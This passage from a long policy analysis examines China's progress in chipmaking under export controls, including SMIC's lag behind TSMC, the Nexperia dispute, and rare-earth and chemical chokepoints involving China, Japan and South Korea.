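The best-known optimist is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who predicted in March 2026 that China would have entirely domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. His prediction is compatible with much of what the sceptics say. ASML's EUV machines could be called pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019. If China's took equally long from 2030, they would enter commercial production in 2043. AI Futures Project's estimates for large-scale production with Chinese EUV machines range from 2037 to 2044.

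China may be able to use its machines before they are profitable. Nikkei Asia found that SMIC and CXMT had lost significant yield by using other kinds of domestic equipment but continued their trials. A government that treats chips as a security matter can pay for bad wafers, and the trials give toolmakers the experience they lack. But subsidies would not make the machines faster, and with 15-watt light sources a factory would need far more machines, mirrors and floor space for each advanced chip. China has also yet to build an EUV machine that makes working chips.

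TNW concludes that Europe's best means of restraining Chinese chipmaking will probably stop working long before the technology gap it was meant to preserve closes, because Dutch licences for China mainly cover immersion machines. That is plausible for the 28 nm node if UBS is right about the next five years. It is less likely at 7 nm, where every chip needs repeated exposures and China would have to produce many more and better machines than Aishengna plans to make in 2027. The ban on EUV sales should stay useful for longer, unless ASML's customers or China find a better way to print chips.

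## Processor chips made in China since 2020

Chinese chipmakers are allowed to import most of the machines they need for mature chips (28 nm and above), but the United States and its allies try to stop them from making advanced ones. The two kinds of chip have had quite different histories since 2020, so China's success with mature chips is a doubtful sign of what will happen at the leading edge, although people who expect chokepoints to expire often cite it as one.

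### China's share of mature chips

According to CSIS, Chinese capacity for mature and commodity chips grew four times faster than world demand between 2014 and 2025, to about half of the world total. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, gives a lower figure. TechPowerUp's *China's Share in Mature Process Capacity Predicted to Hit 29% in 2023* (2023) reports the firm's forecast that China's share of mature capacity would rise from 29 per cent in 2023 to 33 per cent in 2027, while Taiwan's fell from 49 to 42 per cent. TrendForce was probably counting only foundries, which leaves out the many commodity chips made by companies that manufacture their own designs.

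TrendForce's forecast may also have been too low. TrendForce (2024) later expected world mature capacity to grow by 6 per cent in 2025, with Chinese foundries responsible for about 70 per cent of the increase. If China started the year with 30 per cent, it would have ended it with

(30 + 0.7 × 6) ÷ 106 = 32 per cent

That is a gain of two percentage points in a year, twice the pace forecast earlier. According to TrendForce, Chinese foundries still accounted for nearly 70 per cent of the growth in mature capacity on 12-inch wafers, the larger of the two common sizes, in 2026.

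Some of this growth comes from business that other foundries no longer want. TrendForce's *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs* (2026) reports that orders are shifting to China because foundries are moving mature capacity to more profitable power chips and TSMC plans to cut its 12-inch mature capacity. This is an ordinary product cycle, in which the leader gives up an old product to concentrate on newer ones. This growth is therefore weak evidence that Chinese foundries could take business that TSMC wants to keep.

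In the second quarter of 2026, SMIC, China's largest foundry, had its first $3 billion quarter, used 93.7 per cent of its capacity and raised its prices, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). The AI boom also helps its mature-node business. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports unexpectedly strong demand for AI-related chips such as controllers and specialty memory.

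SMIC earned 90.8 per cent of its third-quarter revenue from Chinese customers and 7.8 per cent from American ones. China's share of capacity therefore overstates how many foreign manufacturers buy directly from Chinese foundries, though many more depend on Chinese chips inside the finished components they buy.

### What mature chips are used for

Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026) reports that consumer electronics made up 44 per cent of SMIC's revenue, and industrial and automotive customers 17 per cent. A modern car can contain more than a thousand chips, most of them made with mature processes. They control the engine or battery, the brakes, the airbags and the windows. None of these functions requires a 3 nm processor, and a larger, older chip often handles high voltages better.

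Most weapons also run on mature chips. A missile may stay in production for decades, and its designers want parts that have already survived years of heat and vibration. Researchers who took apart Russian missiles and drones in Ukraine found hundreds of kinds of Western components, many of them ordinary commercial chips. China can make most such chips. American control over chips has therefore lost most of its strategic value for basic military electronics, whatever happens to the frontier gap. The main exceptions are military uses that need a lot of computing, such as training AI models.

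### The Nexperia dispute

In 2025 China showed that mature chips could give it leverage of its own. Nexperia, a Dutch company that was formerly part of Philips, makes diodes, transistors and simple logic chips, many of which sell for a few cents. The Chinese electronics company Wingtech took control of Nexperia in 2019. The United States put Wingtech on its list of restricted companies in December 2024, and on 29 September 2025 it extended such restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by a listed company.

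The next day the Dutch government invoked a 1952 law that let it block decisions at Nexperia, because it feared that the company's knowledge and production would leave Europe. An Amsterdam court then suspended Nexperia's chief executive, the founder of Wingtech. On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations.

Nexperia made most of its wafers in Germany and Britain but sent about 70 per cent of its products to China for packaging. The ban therefore kept European-made chips from reaching European customers. Honda stopped production at a Mexican factory and cut output in the United States and Canada, and other carmakers warned that they might have to do the same. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met on 30 October, Washington suspended its ownership rule for a year and Beijing began to exempt chips for civilian use. The Dutch government suspended its own order on 19 November.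 Supplies remained irregular because the Dutch headquarters had stopped sending wafers to the Chinese packaging plant.

Other companies make equivalents of nearly everything Nexperia sells. But a carmaker tests a substitute part before approving it, which can take months, and may have only a few weeks' stock of the original. If the stock runs out first, the lack of a part worth a few cents can stop a factory. China's power in this case came from packaging, a step Western companies had moved abroad to cut costs, much as Vernon predicted.

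*Chained to China* (2025), a chapter by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, warns that Chinese chokepoints could impose significant short-term costs on the United States. Nexperia fits that description. China's leverage helped win concessions within weeks, but it would probably have weakened within a year or so as carmakers approved other suppliers. Chinese chipmakers that cannot buy EUV machines, by contrast, have no alternative supplier.

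### From TSMC to SMIC

Until 2020, TSMC made the processors that Huawei designed. In May of that year, the United States extended its rules on foreign-made goods to chips that a foundry made to Huawei's designs with American technology. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in mid-September. The last phone processor it made for Huawei, the Kirin 9000, was a 5 nm chip, which put Huawei level with Apple at the time. In December 2020, the United States also restricted SMIC's purchases, especially of equipment needed only for chips of 10 nm and below.

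SMIC already had many immersion machines, which can print 7 nm chips with repeated exposures. In July 2022 analysts identified a SMIC chip made this way, a bitcoin-mining processor that had apparently been on sale for a year. A mining chip repeats one small circuit many times and can still work if some copies fail, so it is a good first product for a process with many defects. A phone processor is much harder to make, but Huawei launched its Mate 60 Pro with one from SMIC in late summer 2023.

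The phone caused alarm in Washington. Brookings' *Ball game's over* is too generous in concluding that Huawei had recovered from the ban and could offer products with chips fully competitive with American ones. The new processor was made on a 7 nm process, a generation older than the one TSMC had used for the Kirin 9000 three years earlier. Huawei could sell a good phone again, but its processors were no longer at the leading edge.

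SMIC uses a later process, N+3, to make the Kirin 9030 processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max. *SMIC narrows Intel's metal pitch gap* (Li and Yang, 2026) classifies N+3 as SMIC's third 7 nm-class generation. It reports that in places the metal pitch, the distance from one wire to the next, is narrower than on a chip that Intel makes with its most advanced process, 18A. SMIC's pitch is an achievement with immersion machines, but it is a poor guide to which process is better because Intel moved the wires that carry power to the back of the chip, which lets it space out the remaining wires on the front.

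Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports that SMIC's N+3 process fits more switches into the same area than the company's earlier processes but remains significantly less efficient than foreign competitors' processes. Less efficient chips shorten a phone's battery life and raise a data centre's electricity and cooling bills.

### How far SMIC is behind TSMC

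The table lists the years in which TSMC and SMIC began volume production at each main node. The dates come from company announcements, except those for SMIC's 7 nm process, which come from products that outside analysts took apart.

| Node | TSMC | SMIC | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 2011 | 2015 | 4 years |
| 16/14 nm | 2015 | 2019 | 4 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2021 (mining chip), 2023 (phone processor) | 3 or 5 years |
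| 5 nm | 2020 | Not by late 2026, unless N+3 counts (2025) | At least 6 years, or 5 with N+3 |
| 3 nm | 2022 | Not by late 2026 | At least 4 years |
| 2 nm | 2025 | Not by late 2026 | At least 1 year |

The lag was steady at four years before 2020. It then shrank to three years if the mining chip counts as volume production, or grew to five if only the phone processor counts. Experienced staff, as well as equipment, contributed to SMIC's progress in this period. Liang Mong-song, who had led research at TSMC and then worked at Samsung, joined SMIC as co-chief executive in 2017.

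The lags for the newest nodes are still growing, so they say little about the present distance between the companies. For that one needs the frontier gap:

frontier gap = current year − year in which TSMC reached SMIC's present best

SMIC's lag behind TSMC, measured as the time since TSMC introduced a comparable process, was four years in 2019 and three in 2021, when SMIC made the mining chip. In late 2026 SMIC's best process is still 7 nm-class, which TSMC introduced in 2018, so the lag is eight years. It is six years if SMIC's N+3 is counted as equal to TSMC's 5 nm process, though that overstates N+3. Either way, the lag is longer than it was before the controls.

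Counting generations gives a similar result. SMIC was one main node behind TSMC in 2021 and is now three behind, or two if N+3 is treated generously. Intel and Samsung are also at the front. Both had 2 nm products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026).

SMIC made its first 7 nm chips only three years after TSMC, but its 7 nm output is more than seven years behind. In the last quarter of 2018, soon after it began 7 nm production, TSMC earned roughly $2 billion from it, or 23 per cent of its wafer revenue. SMIC's quarterly revenue from all its processes first reached $3 billion in 2026. To match TSMC's 2018 figure, SMIC would have needed two thirds of that revenue to come from 7 nm chips, which is very unlikely for a company that sells mostly to makers of consumer goods, cars and industrial equipment.

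SMIC's 14 nm chips provided about 1 per cent of its revenue in their first quarter of production, so measuring SMIC's lag from the start of production understates it. Measuring from first deliveries understated the Soviet lag in the same way.

TSMC has recently earned about three quarters of its wafer revenue from 7 nm and newer processes. Since its total revenue is about 13 times SMIC's, its advanced chips alone earn about ten times as much as everything SMIC makes. The gap in wafer numbers is smaller than the gap in revenue, because TSMC charges far more for a 3 nm wafer than for an older one. But the revenue gap leaves little doubt that China lacks the strength in leading-edge chips that it has in mature ones.

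### Yield, cost and output

Neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes its 7 nm yields. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC charged 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC for advanced chips and had less than a third of TSMC's yield. At those figures, a working chip from SMIC would cost more than four times as much as one from TSMC. A year later the newspaper reported that the yield of Huawei's newest AI processor had risen from about 20 per cent to nearly 40.

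A yield figure means little without the size of the chip, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, and any one of them ruins a chip,

yield = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)

Suppose a factory has 0.15 defects per square centimetre. Then 86 per cent of its 1-square-centimetre phone processors work, but only 41 per cent of its 6-square-centimetre AI processors do. Halving the defects raises these yields to 93 and 64 per cent, so the same wafers produce 8 per cent more working phone processors and 57 per cent more working AI processors. An improvement at SMIC that adds little to its output of phone processors could therefore increase China's supply of AI processors considerably.

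*The Lithography Loophole* (2026), published by AEI, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls on machines, concludes that China's several hundred DUV machines are enough to print millions of advanced logic dies in 2026. (A die is the piece of silicon cut from the wafer, and one AI processor may use several.) A rough calculation is consistent with this. A 12-inch wafer has room for about 90 dies of 6 square centimetres. At a yield of 41 per cent, 37 of them work, so three million good dies would take about 81,000 wafers a year, or 6,800 a month. That is below outside estimates of SMIC's 7 nm capacity in late 2025, which ranged from about 20,000 to 50,000 wafers a month.

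By that calculation, SMIC should have capacity to spare. Yet *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) finds that a lack of 7 nm manufacturing capacity holds back Chinese AI chip companies more immediately than any weakness in design. Huawei's phone processors take up some of that capacity. Demand may also be enormous, or SMIC's actual capacity and yield may be lower than outsiders believe.

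SMIC, Hua Hong and chipmakers linked to Huawei all plan to expand production at 7 nm and even 5 nm, according to Nikkei Asia's reporting in *China Loads Up On US Chip Tools Via Southeast Asia*. *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (Khalid, 2026) reports that Huawei is building factories in Shenzhen that are meant to produce 7 nm chips on a commercial scale as early as 2026. If these plans succeed, China's output could grow quickly while its gap with the most advanced chipmakers stays the same or widens. In a similar forecast, TrendForce analyst Joanne Chiang told Electronics360, an engineering news site, that she expects China's domestic supply chain to improve steadily over the next five years, without a sudden leap to the leading edge.

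Output is the more important measure for a government that cares mainly about how many AI processors China can make. *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) argues that controls have slowed China's chipmakers, but that older machines are still letting China narrow the gap in AI hardware. Both can be true, because a factory with enough immersion machines can make more chips every year without reaching a new node.

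### Whether controls helped Chinese suppliers

In September 2026 news sites reported that American export controls had helped China remove its own chokepoints. TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* took this from the South China Morning Post, which had cited data from the investment bank Morgan Stanley. The bank examined 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's Star Market between 2022 and 2026. Companies working on technologies for which China depends on foreigners made up about a fifth of new listings in 2026, up from less than a tenth in 2022. Morgan Stanley identified 21 such companies in 2026, 19 of them closely connected with semiconductors. On a looser definition, the share of companies contributing to self-sufficiency rose from 41 to about 60 per cent.

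These numbers show where Chinese investors' money is going, but not whether the controls sent it there, because the count has no comparison with companies or industries that the controls did not affect. Chinese regulators also decide which companies may list, and since 2023 they have restricted new listings while favouring strategic technologies, which alone would raise the share of chokepoint companies. A company that has raised money to make photoresist also may not yet be able to make it well enough for a 7 nm factory.

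*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides much better evidence of cause, though from an earlier policy. In 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of certain civilian goods with military uses. The study compares Chinese firms that imported these goods with firms that imported similar goods that the rule narrowly excluded. The two groups should have developed similarly without the rule, so a later difference between them is probably due to it.

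The affected firms sharply cut their imports of the restricted goods. Relative to the other group, their research spending rose by 49.1 per cent, their patents by 41.3 per cent and their active inventors by 30.4 per cent. Patents in related technologies rose by 65.1 per cent and patents on other subjects by 41.6 per cent, so the firms were doing more than replacing the restricted goods.

This supports the view that denial makes imitators try harder. It doesn't show whether they succeed, since patents and research budgets measure effort better than results. A firm can double its research spending and still take longer to reach its goal than if it could have bought the foreign product. The missing goods of 2007 were also generally easier to replace than a modern lithography machine.

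Studies of more recent controls look at who replaced the American suppliers. *Export Restrictions Have Real Costs for U.S. Companies, Report Finds*, the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of one such study, puts the American suppliers' combined loss in market value at $130 billion, or $857 million per affected supplier. The targeted Chinese firms quickly found new suppliers in China and also bought more from other foreign companies, many of them based in countries allied with the United States.

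Replacing American supplies with Chinese ones builds up Chinese industry, but buying from Japan or the Netherlands leaves China as dependent as before, on governments that Washington can try to persuade. The distinction matters when reading a European Commission study that *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties* (Klement, 2026) summarises. American chip exports to China fell by 22 to 36 per cent, other countries filled much of the gap, and China's share of the world chip industry rose by 18 per cent between 2017 and 2023. Klement concludes that the bans did nothing to slow China's rise. But most of that growth must have been in mature chips, which China was free to make, so it cannot show whether the controls slowed growth in advanced chips.

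*America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (Khalid, 2026) cites a survey by the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies in China. Of the companies with delayed export licences, 82 per cent said that a Chinese or other non-American supplier could already take the order. They may be right about many of the goods, but they have an interest in getting their licences, and industry's claims about who was making powerful servers proved unreliable in 2002. The survey also does not show whether the substitutes are as good.

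Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) note in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* that there is still little research on how the controls affect the targeted firms' finances.

SMIC's record is the best contrary evidence, because the company has fallen further behind the leading chipmakers despite a guaranteed market and generous state support. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* considers the existing controls effective but in need of constant updating, because Huawei keeps building a network of factories to get around them. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) similarly credits well-designed controls with raising China's costs and lengthening its timelines.

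Much of what China has achieved also came from imports that the controls allowed. Chinese firms legally bought more than $38 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, according to California Insider's *Probe Finds Loopholes Fuel China's Chipmaking Industry*, and state-owned companies accounted for $26.2 billion of it. Those machines could have made China stronger whether or not the controls spurred its own chipmaking. Crediting the controls for a new Chinese factory therefore requires knowing how many of its machines came from America, Japan and the Netherlands.

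### China without the controls

China's present chip policy dates from 2014, when the government published a national plan and set up its first large chip fund. That was five years before Washington restricted Huawei and eight before the October 2022 export controls. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* quotes an American industry association's estimate that the state has committed well over $150 billion to the industry for 2014 to 2030. China would have spent much of this without the controls.

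The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that before 2018 American companies could sell China a wide range of products and services from all parts of the supply chain. These sales earned the companies revenue and helped China develop some competitive capabilities. Mature-node technology, open-source technology and staff training remain largely open to China.

Such help has also strengthened China's electric car industry. According to CSIS, Tesla helped expand and improve the Chinese supply chain, which now also supplies its competitors. Most of Tesla's early Chinese employees reportedly work for rival firms. CSIS does not claim that export controls would have prevented this, but the example counts against the view that China would have stayed dependent on foreign chips if Washington had kept allowing their sale.

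Before the controls, government money could not easily secure customers for Chinese chips, as Baums points out, and Chinese foundries likewise preferred foreign machines. The controls changed demand for Chinese chips and machines more than they changed government spending. James says SMIC has gained a captive market in AI chips. Huawei has gathered about 2,000 companies around it from across the supply chain, according to the policy journal American Affairs. A toolmaker in that group can now test its machines in a working factory, which few customers would have allowed in 2018.

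Without the export controls, SMIC would probably have received the EUV machine it ordered, and might have made 5 nm chips several years ago. Huawei would probably still be ordering its best chips from TSMC, and would have had little reason to finance Chinese toolmakers. China would then have had more advanced chips in 2026, but a weaker industry for making them without foreign help.

The controls harm China's chip industry sooner than they can help it. Huawei lost access to 5 nm chips within four months of the 2020 rule, and SMIC has been without EUV machines since 2019. Chinese toolmakers and materials companies need many years to turn new customers and money into products that work at 7 nm, let alone 5 nm. SMIC's wider gap in 2026 therefore reflects most of the harm denial has done to China so far, but little of what China may eventually gain.

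## Rare earths and chipmaking chemicals: chokepoints in mature technologies

China's strongest chokepoint is rare-earth refining, a chemical process that Western firms were already using in the 1960s, although no Chinese company can yet build ASML's best machine. Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, puts China's share of the world total at roughly 90 per cent. China's dominance of such an old process counts against the belief that only new technologies can be chokepoints. Rare earths and three chemicals that Japan restricted in 2019 provide evidence on this belief and on another common one, that a government can use a chokepoint only once because its customers then find other suppliers.

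### How ore becomes a magnet

The rare earths are 17 metals with very similar chemistry. Most are not scarce, but they occur mixed together in ore. The light ones include neodymium and praseodymium, the basis of the strongest permanent magnets. The heavy ones include dysprosium and terbium, which keep those magnets working when they get hot, for example in a car motor.

To separate the metals, a refinery dissolves the ore in acid and stirs in an organic solvent that takes up one element slightly more readily than its neighbour. The two liquids then settle into layers, and the refinery repeats the process with each layer. If the solvent prefers one element by a factor of 1.5,

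ratio of the two elements after n stages = ratio at the start × 1.5^n

Starting from equal amounts of two elements, 17 stages give a ratio of about 1,000 to 1. A real plant has hundreds of stages, because it has to recover nearly all of both elements and do the same for every other pair in the ore. The chemistry is in textbooks, but a long line of tanks can take weeks to stabilize, and operators have to adjust it to each ore.

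A magnet maker then turns the separated oxide into metal, melts it with iron and boron, and grinds the alloy into a powder with grains a few thousandths of a millimetre across. It presses the powder in a magnetic field to line up the grains, heats them until they fuse, and cuts and coats the magnet. A country that opens a mine without these later steps still has to send its ore abroad.

### From California to Inner Mongolia

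From the mid-1960s to the 1980s, most of the world's rare earths came from one American mine, Mountain Pass in California. China had several advantages. Its largest deposit, in Inner Mongolia, is also an iron mine, so iron sales helped pay for the mining. Clays in southern China are unusually rich in heavy rare earths. In the 1970s, the chemist Xu Guangxian worked out how to calculate the stages a separation plant needs, which made new plants quicker to design. Wages were low, and refineries could dump their waste cheaply.

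Mountain Pass stopped separating rare earths in 1998, after its pipeline had repeatedly leaked radioactive waste water, and stopped mining in 2002. U.S. magnet production also shrank. General Motors was one of two companies that developed neodymium magnets in the early 1980s. In 1995 it sold its magnet business to a group that included Chinese state-linked companies, which later moved production from Indiana to China.

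The rare-earth industry had moved to where production was cheapest, as Vernon's theory predicts for a standardised product, but nearly all of it was in one country. In 2010 China mined about 97 per cent of the world's rare earths and did almost all the separation.

### Japan after 2010

In September 2010 Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with the Japanese coast guard near islands both countries claim. Chinese rare-earth shipments to Japan then largely stopped for about two months. China denied ordering an embargo, and researchers still disagree about how complete the stoppage was. China had already cut its export quotas for all countries that summer. *The Burn and the Choke* (Camba 2026), an essay in the online magazine War on the Rocks, reports that by some estimates prices rose tenfold.

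The Japanese government budgeted about 100 billion yen for recycling, stockpiles, foreign mines and helping manufacturers use smaller amounts of rare earths. A state agency and the trading company Sojitz put $250 million into Lynas, which mines rare earths in Western Australia and separates them in Malaysia. China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90 per cent in 2010 to about 60 per cent by the end of the decade.

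However, Lynas produced no separated dysprosium or terbium until 2025, so Japan still depended on China for nearly all its heavy rare earths. China's share of world mining fell below 70 per cent in the late 2010s, mostly because Australia, Myanmar and the United States mined more, but it is now about 70 per cent again. China's share of refining fell much less, because some of the new mines, including a reopened Mountain Pass, sent their output to China for separation.

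### The 2025 controls and the truce

China had required licences for exports of gallium, germanium and graphite since 2023. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, it extended licensing to seven medium and heavy rare earths. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* points out that the rule applied to every country, not only the United States. Within weeks, Ford temporarily closed an American car factory because it had run short of magnets.

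The United States replied with controls on chip-design software and on ethane, a raw material for plastics. In June the two governments agreed that China would grant rare-earth licences, while the United States would lift its new controls and allow sales of one of Nvidia's weaker AI chips. The truce lasted until 29 September, when the United States introduced the rule on subsidiaries that set off the Nexperia dispute. Ten days later China added five elements to its export controls and claimed authority over foreign products containing Chinese rare earths, as the United States does over foreign-made chips. At the end of October both sides suspended these newest measures for a year.

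The truce is still in force in December 2026, but only through short extensions. On 9 November China extended its suspension of the October 2025 controls to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China has also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports. It still bars sales to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

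China never suspended the April 2025 licensing of the seven elements, according to the newsletter Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The truce therefore leaves in place the rule that had stopped production at car factories.

### Japan is cut off again

In January 2026 China restricted exports to Japan of goods with both civilian and military uses, after Japan suggested that it might intervene militarily if China attacked Taiwan. China did not specify which items it meant (Chavez 2026, *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses*). CSIS reports that rare-earth shipments to Japan fell by 78 per cent in the first two months.

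Japan had fifteen years to prepare but was still badly exposed in heavy rare earths. Global Times, citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reports that Japan imported only 13 tonnes of ferro-dysprosium, an alloy for magnets, in the first half of 2026, 82 per cent less than in the same period of 2024. In four of the six months, none came from China. Imports of yttrium oxide fell by 74 per cent. Some of this drop must be due to the worldwide licensing of April 2025. But China's exports of the seven elements to Japan fell by 51 per cent from the first half of 2025, while its exports to the whole world fell by 16 per cent, so the restrictions aimed at Japan evidently had a large effect too.

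China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026) reports that in August 2026 China's exports of rare-earth compounds to Japan were 48 per cent lower than a year earlier, while exports of finished magnets were only 17 per cent lower. Magnet exports had fallen by 52 per cent in July, so one month is weak evidence of a lasting difference. If the difference persists, it will hurt Japan's magnet makers more than the companies that buy magnets.

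The shortage has also reached chipmaking equipment. Yttrium is used in coatings that protect the inside of chipmaking machines, and germanium in lenses for carbon dioxide lasers, which cut wafers, drill holes and help generate EUV light. The South Korean newspaper ETNews reported on 1 December 2026 that Japanese lens makers had started the year with about twelve months' stock of germanium and had nearly run out. South Korean laser manufacturers now wait three to four years for the lenses, up from at most about a year.

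Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wants industrial-scale trials of seabed mining near the Pacific island of Minamitorishima to start in 2027, and Sojitz hopes to open new mines in South-East Asia with Lynas, according to Global Times. But Nikkei concluded that the only measure with any immediate effect was to ask China to resume exports.

### Why so few new refineries

Customers can stop depending on some dominant suppliers quickly. In January 2020 the United States imported about three quarters of its medical masks from China, which then restricted exports. Fishman notes that American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year. By contrast, a typical rare-earth mine takes nine years to reach production. Masks and rare earths are both mature products, but investors in a mine have to guess the price a decade ahead.

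They have had good reason to be pessimistic. Prices collapsed after 2011, as buyers found ways to use less and speculators sold their stocks. Molycorp, which had borrowed heavily to reopen Mountain Pass, went bankrupt in 2015, a few months after China ended its export quotas. Technical problems contributed to its failure, as well as low prices. But Lynas had difficulties too, and it survived largely because its Japanese lenders were willing to wait for repayment.

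The fixed mixture of elements in the ore makes profits thinner still. Every tonne of neodymium comes with a larger amount of cerium and lanthanum, which sell for very little, so neodymium sales have to cover most of the mine's costs. Separation also needs a lot of acid and leaves waste that can be radioactive. Handling this waste properly raises a refinery's costs, and the refinery may still face local opposition, as Lynas did in Malaysia.

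Suppose a new refinery needs $80 per kilogram to cover its costs, and Chinese producers sell at $60. If it makes 5,000 tonnes a year, it loses

5,000,000 kg × ($80 − $60) = $100 million a year

Chinese producers can keep such a plant from opening without selling at a loss. Spare capacity and a record of letting prices fall after a crisis are enough to make banks hesitate to lend.

For a government, $100 million a year would be cheap insurance. Fishman cites an estimate by US Geological Survey researchers that losing 30 per cent of American neodymium supply would cost the economy more than $600 billion. By comparison, China earned about $3.4 billion from all its exports of rare earths and magnets in 2024. The estimate looks high for a single metal, but even a tenth of it would be about 18 times China's export revenue. A mining company is paid for the metal but not for keeping car factories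 open, which is what Ding and Dafoe mean by an externality.

Until 2025 the United States mostly left the problem to the market. That July the Defense Department bought a stake in MP Materials, the new owner of Mountain Pass, and guaranteed it $110 per kilogram of neodymium and praseodymium for ten years, nearly twice the Chinese price at the time. The guarantee removes the main risk that ruined earlier investors. But it came fifteen years after the first warning, and dysprosium and terbium remain harder to replace.

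### Japan's restrictions on South Korea in 2019

On 4 July 2019, Japan began to require a separate licence for each shipment of three chemicals to South Korea. They were photoresist, hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers, and fluorinated polyimide, a film used mostly in flexible displays. Japan said South Korea had failed to prevent the resale of sensitive goods. Most of the press interpreted the rule as retaliation for South Korean court rulings on wartime forced labour. Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023.

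The shares in the table are South Korean trade association figures from Asia Business Daily's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate*.

| Chemical | Japan's share of Korean imports, 2019 | Share in 2022 | Main replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 32.2% | 7.7% | Korean refiners, partly using Chinese raw material |
| Photoresist | 88.3% | 77.4% | A partly Japanese-owned plant in Belgium |
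| Fluorinated polyimide | 42.9% | 33.3% | Korean manufacturers, in part |

Of the three chemicals Japan restricted, only hydrogen fluoride shows a clear break in trade. Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, compared Japan's exports of the three chemicals to South Korea with its exports of similar products and its sales to other countries. They estimate that the restrictions immediately cut hydrogen fluoride exports by 96.8 per cent. South Korea's imports of the chemical from Japan fell from $66.9 million in 2018 to $9.4 million in 2020, according to Asia Business Daily, and were $8.3 million in 2022. South Korean chipmakers turned first to Taiwan and then to the domestic firms Solbrain and SK Materials, which began mass production in 2020.

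South Korea still depended partly on foreign suppliers. ETNews warned that Chinese suppliers had replaced some of the Japanese ones, and that China dominates production of the raw acid, which Japan had only imported and purified. SemiMedia's *South Korea pushes semiconductor material self-sufficiency, but key gaps remain* (2025) reports that Japan still leads in the dry form of hydrogen fluoride, which the most advanced chips need.

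South Korea's photoresist imports from Japan dipped in 2019, but by 2020 they were worth more than before the restrictions. They reached $367 million in 2021, according to Asia Business Daily. Japan's share fell only because imports from other countries grew faster. Makioka and Zhang found that imports from Belgium rose more than tenfold straight after the announcement, from a very low base. Most of that increase came from higher prices per kilogram, which suggests that Samsung was buying expensive resist for EUV lithography from Belgium. The Belgian supplier was a joint venture between the research centre imec and JSR, a Japanese company.

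South Korea had therefore found a supplier outside Japan, but one still tied to Japanese companies. In 2025 three Japanese firms still held 97 per cent of the market for EUV photoresist, according to SemiMedia. A Japanese state-backed fund had bought one of them, JSR, in 2024. Another, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, finished a $73 million chip-materials plant in South Korea in September 2026 (Cheng 2026, *TOK completes KRW101 billion facility in South Korea*). Such plants make a sudden halt in shipments from Japan less dangerous, but their owners are still subject to the Japanese government.

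Makioka and Zhang found no noticeable effect from the restrictions on fluorinated polyimide. South Korea already bought this kind of material from the United States, China and Germany as well as Japan, and the restrictions covered only some of it.

One reason for the difference is that hydrogen fluoride is a single compound, so a chipmaker can use any product that meets its purity specification. A photoresist is a mixture that its maker adjusts to a particular customer's process and reformulates as lithography advances. Officials also examined hydrogen fluoride more strictly because it can be used to make chemical weapons. They restricted less than 1 per cent of photoresist by weight, mainly the EUV kind, and in December 2019 they allowed three-year licences for some of it. South Korean firms therefore had less reason to replace photoresist, and this case does not show how they would have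 managed in a long and complete cutoff.

Even partial replacement raised costs. Jeong In-gyo, a trade economist at Inha University, estimated that South Korean buyers paid 110 or 120 won for materials that would otherwise have cost 100. Chipmakers could afford this increase for materials that make up a small part of a chip's cost.

### Whether the chip chokepoint lasts longer

Camba concludes that America's power would outlast China's if both countries pushed their chokepoints to the limit. Camba argues that a rare-earth cutoff has most of its effect at the start, because high prices then attract private investment and government money. Projects in Australia, Canada and Norway could greatly weaken China's position by the early 2030s. Export controls on chips, by contrast, keep China from learning how to make them. Camba also suggests that China's rare earths are easier to replace, since many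 countries have deposits and the separation methods came from the West, while the United States and its allies supply about 90 per cent of chipmaking equipment.

Camba's examples are too weak to support the conclusion about how long chokepoints last. Camba cites Japan's response to China's 2010 rare earth export restrictions as proof that customers adapt, but in 2026 China could still seriously harm Japan by restricting the same materials. Camba also cites Europe, which replaced most of its Russian energy imports in less than two years. Europe could buy gas from other countries that already produced it, whereas hardly anyone outside China separates dysprosium.

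How long a customer remains exposed depends on its stocks as well as on new plants:

years of shortage = years to build a replacement − years of stock

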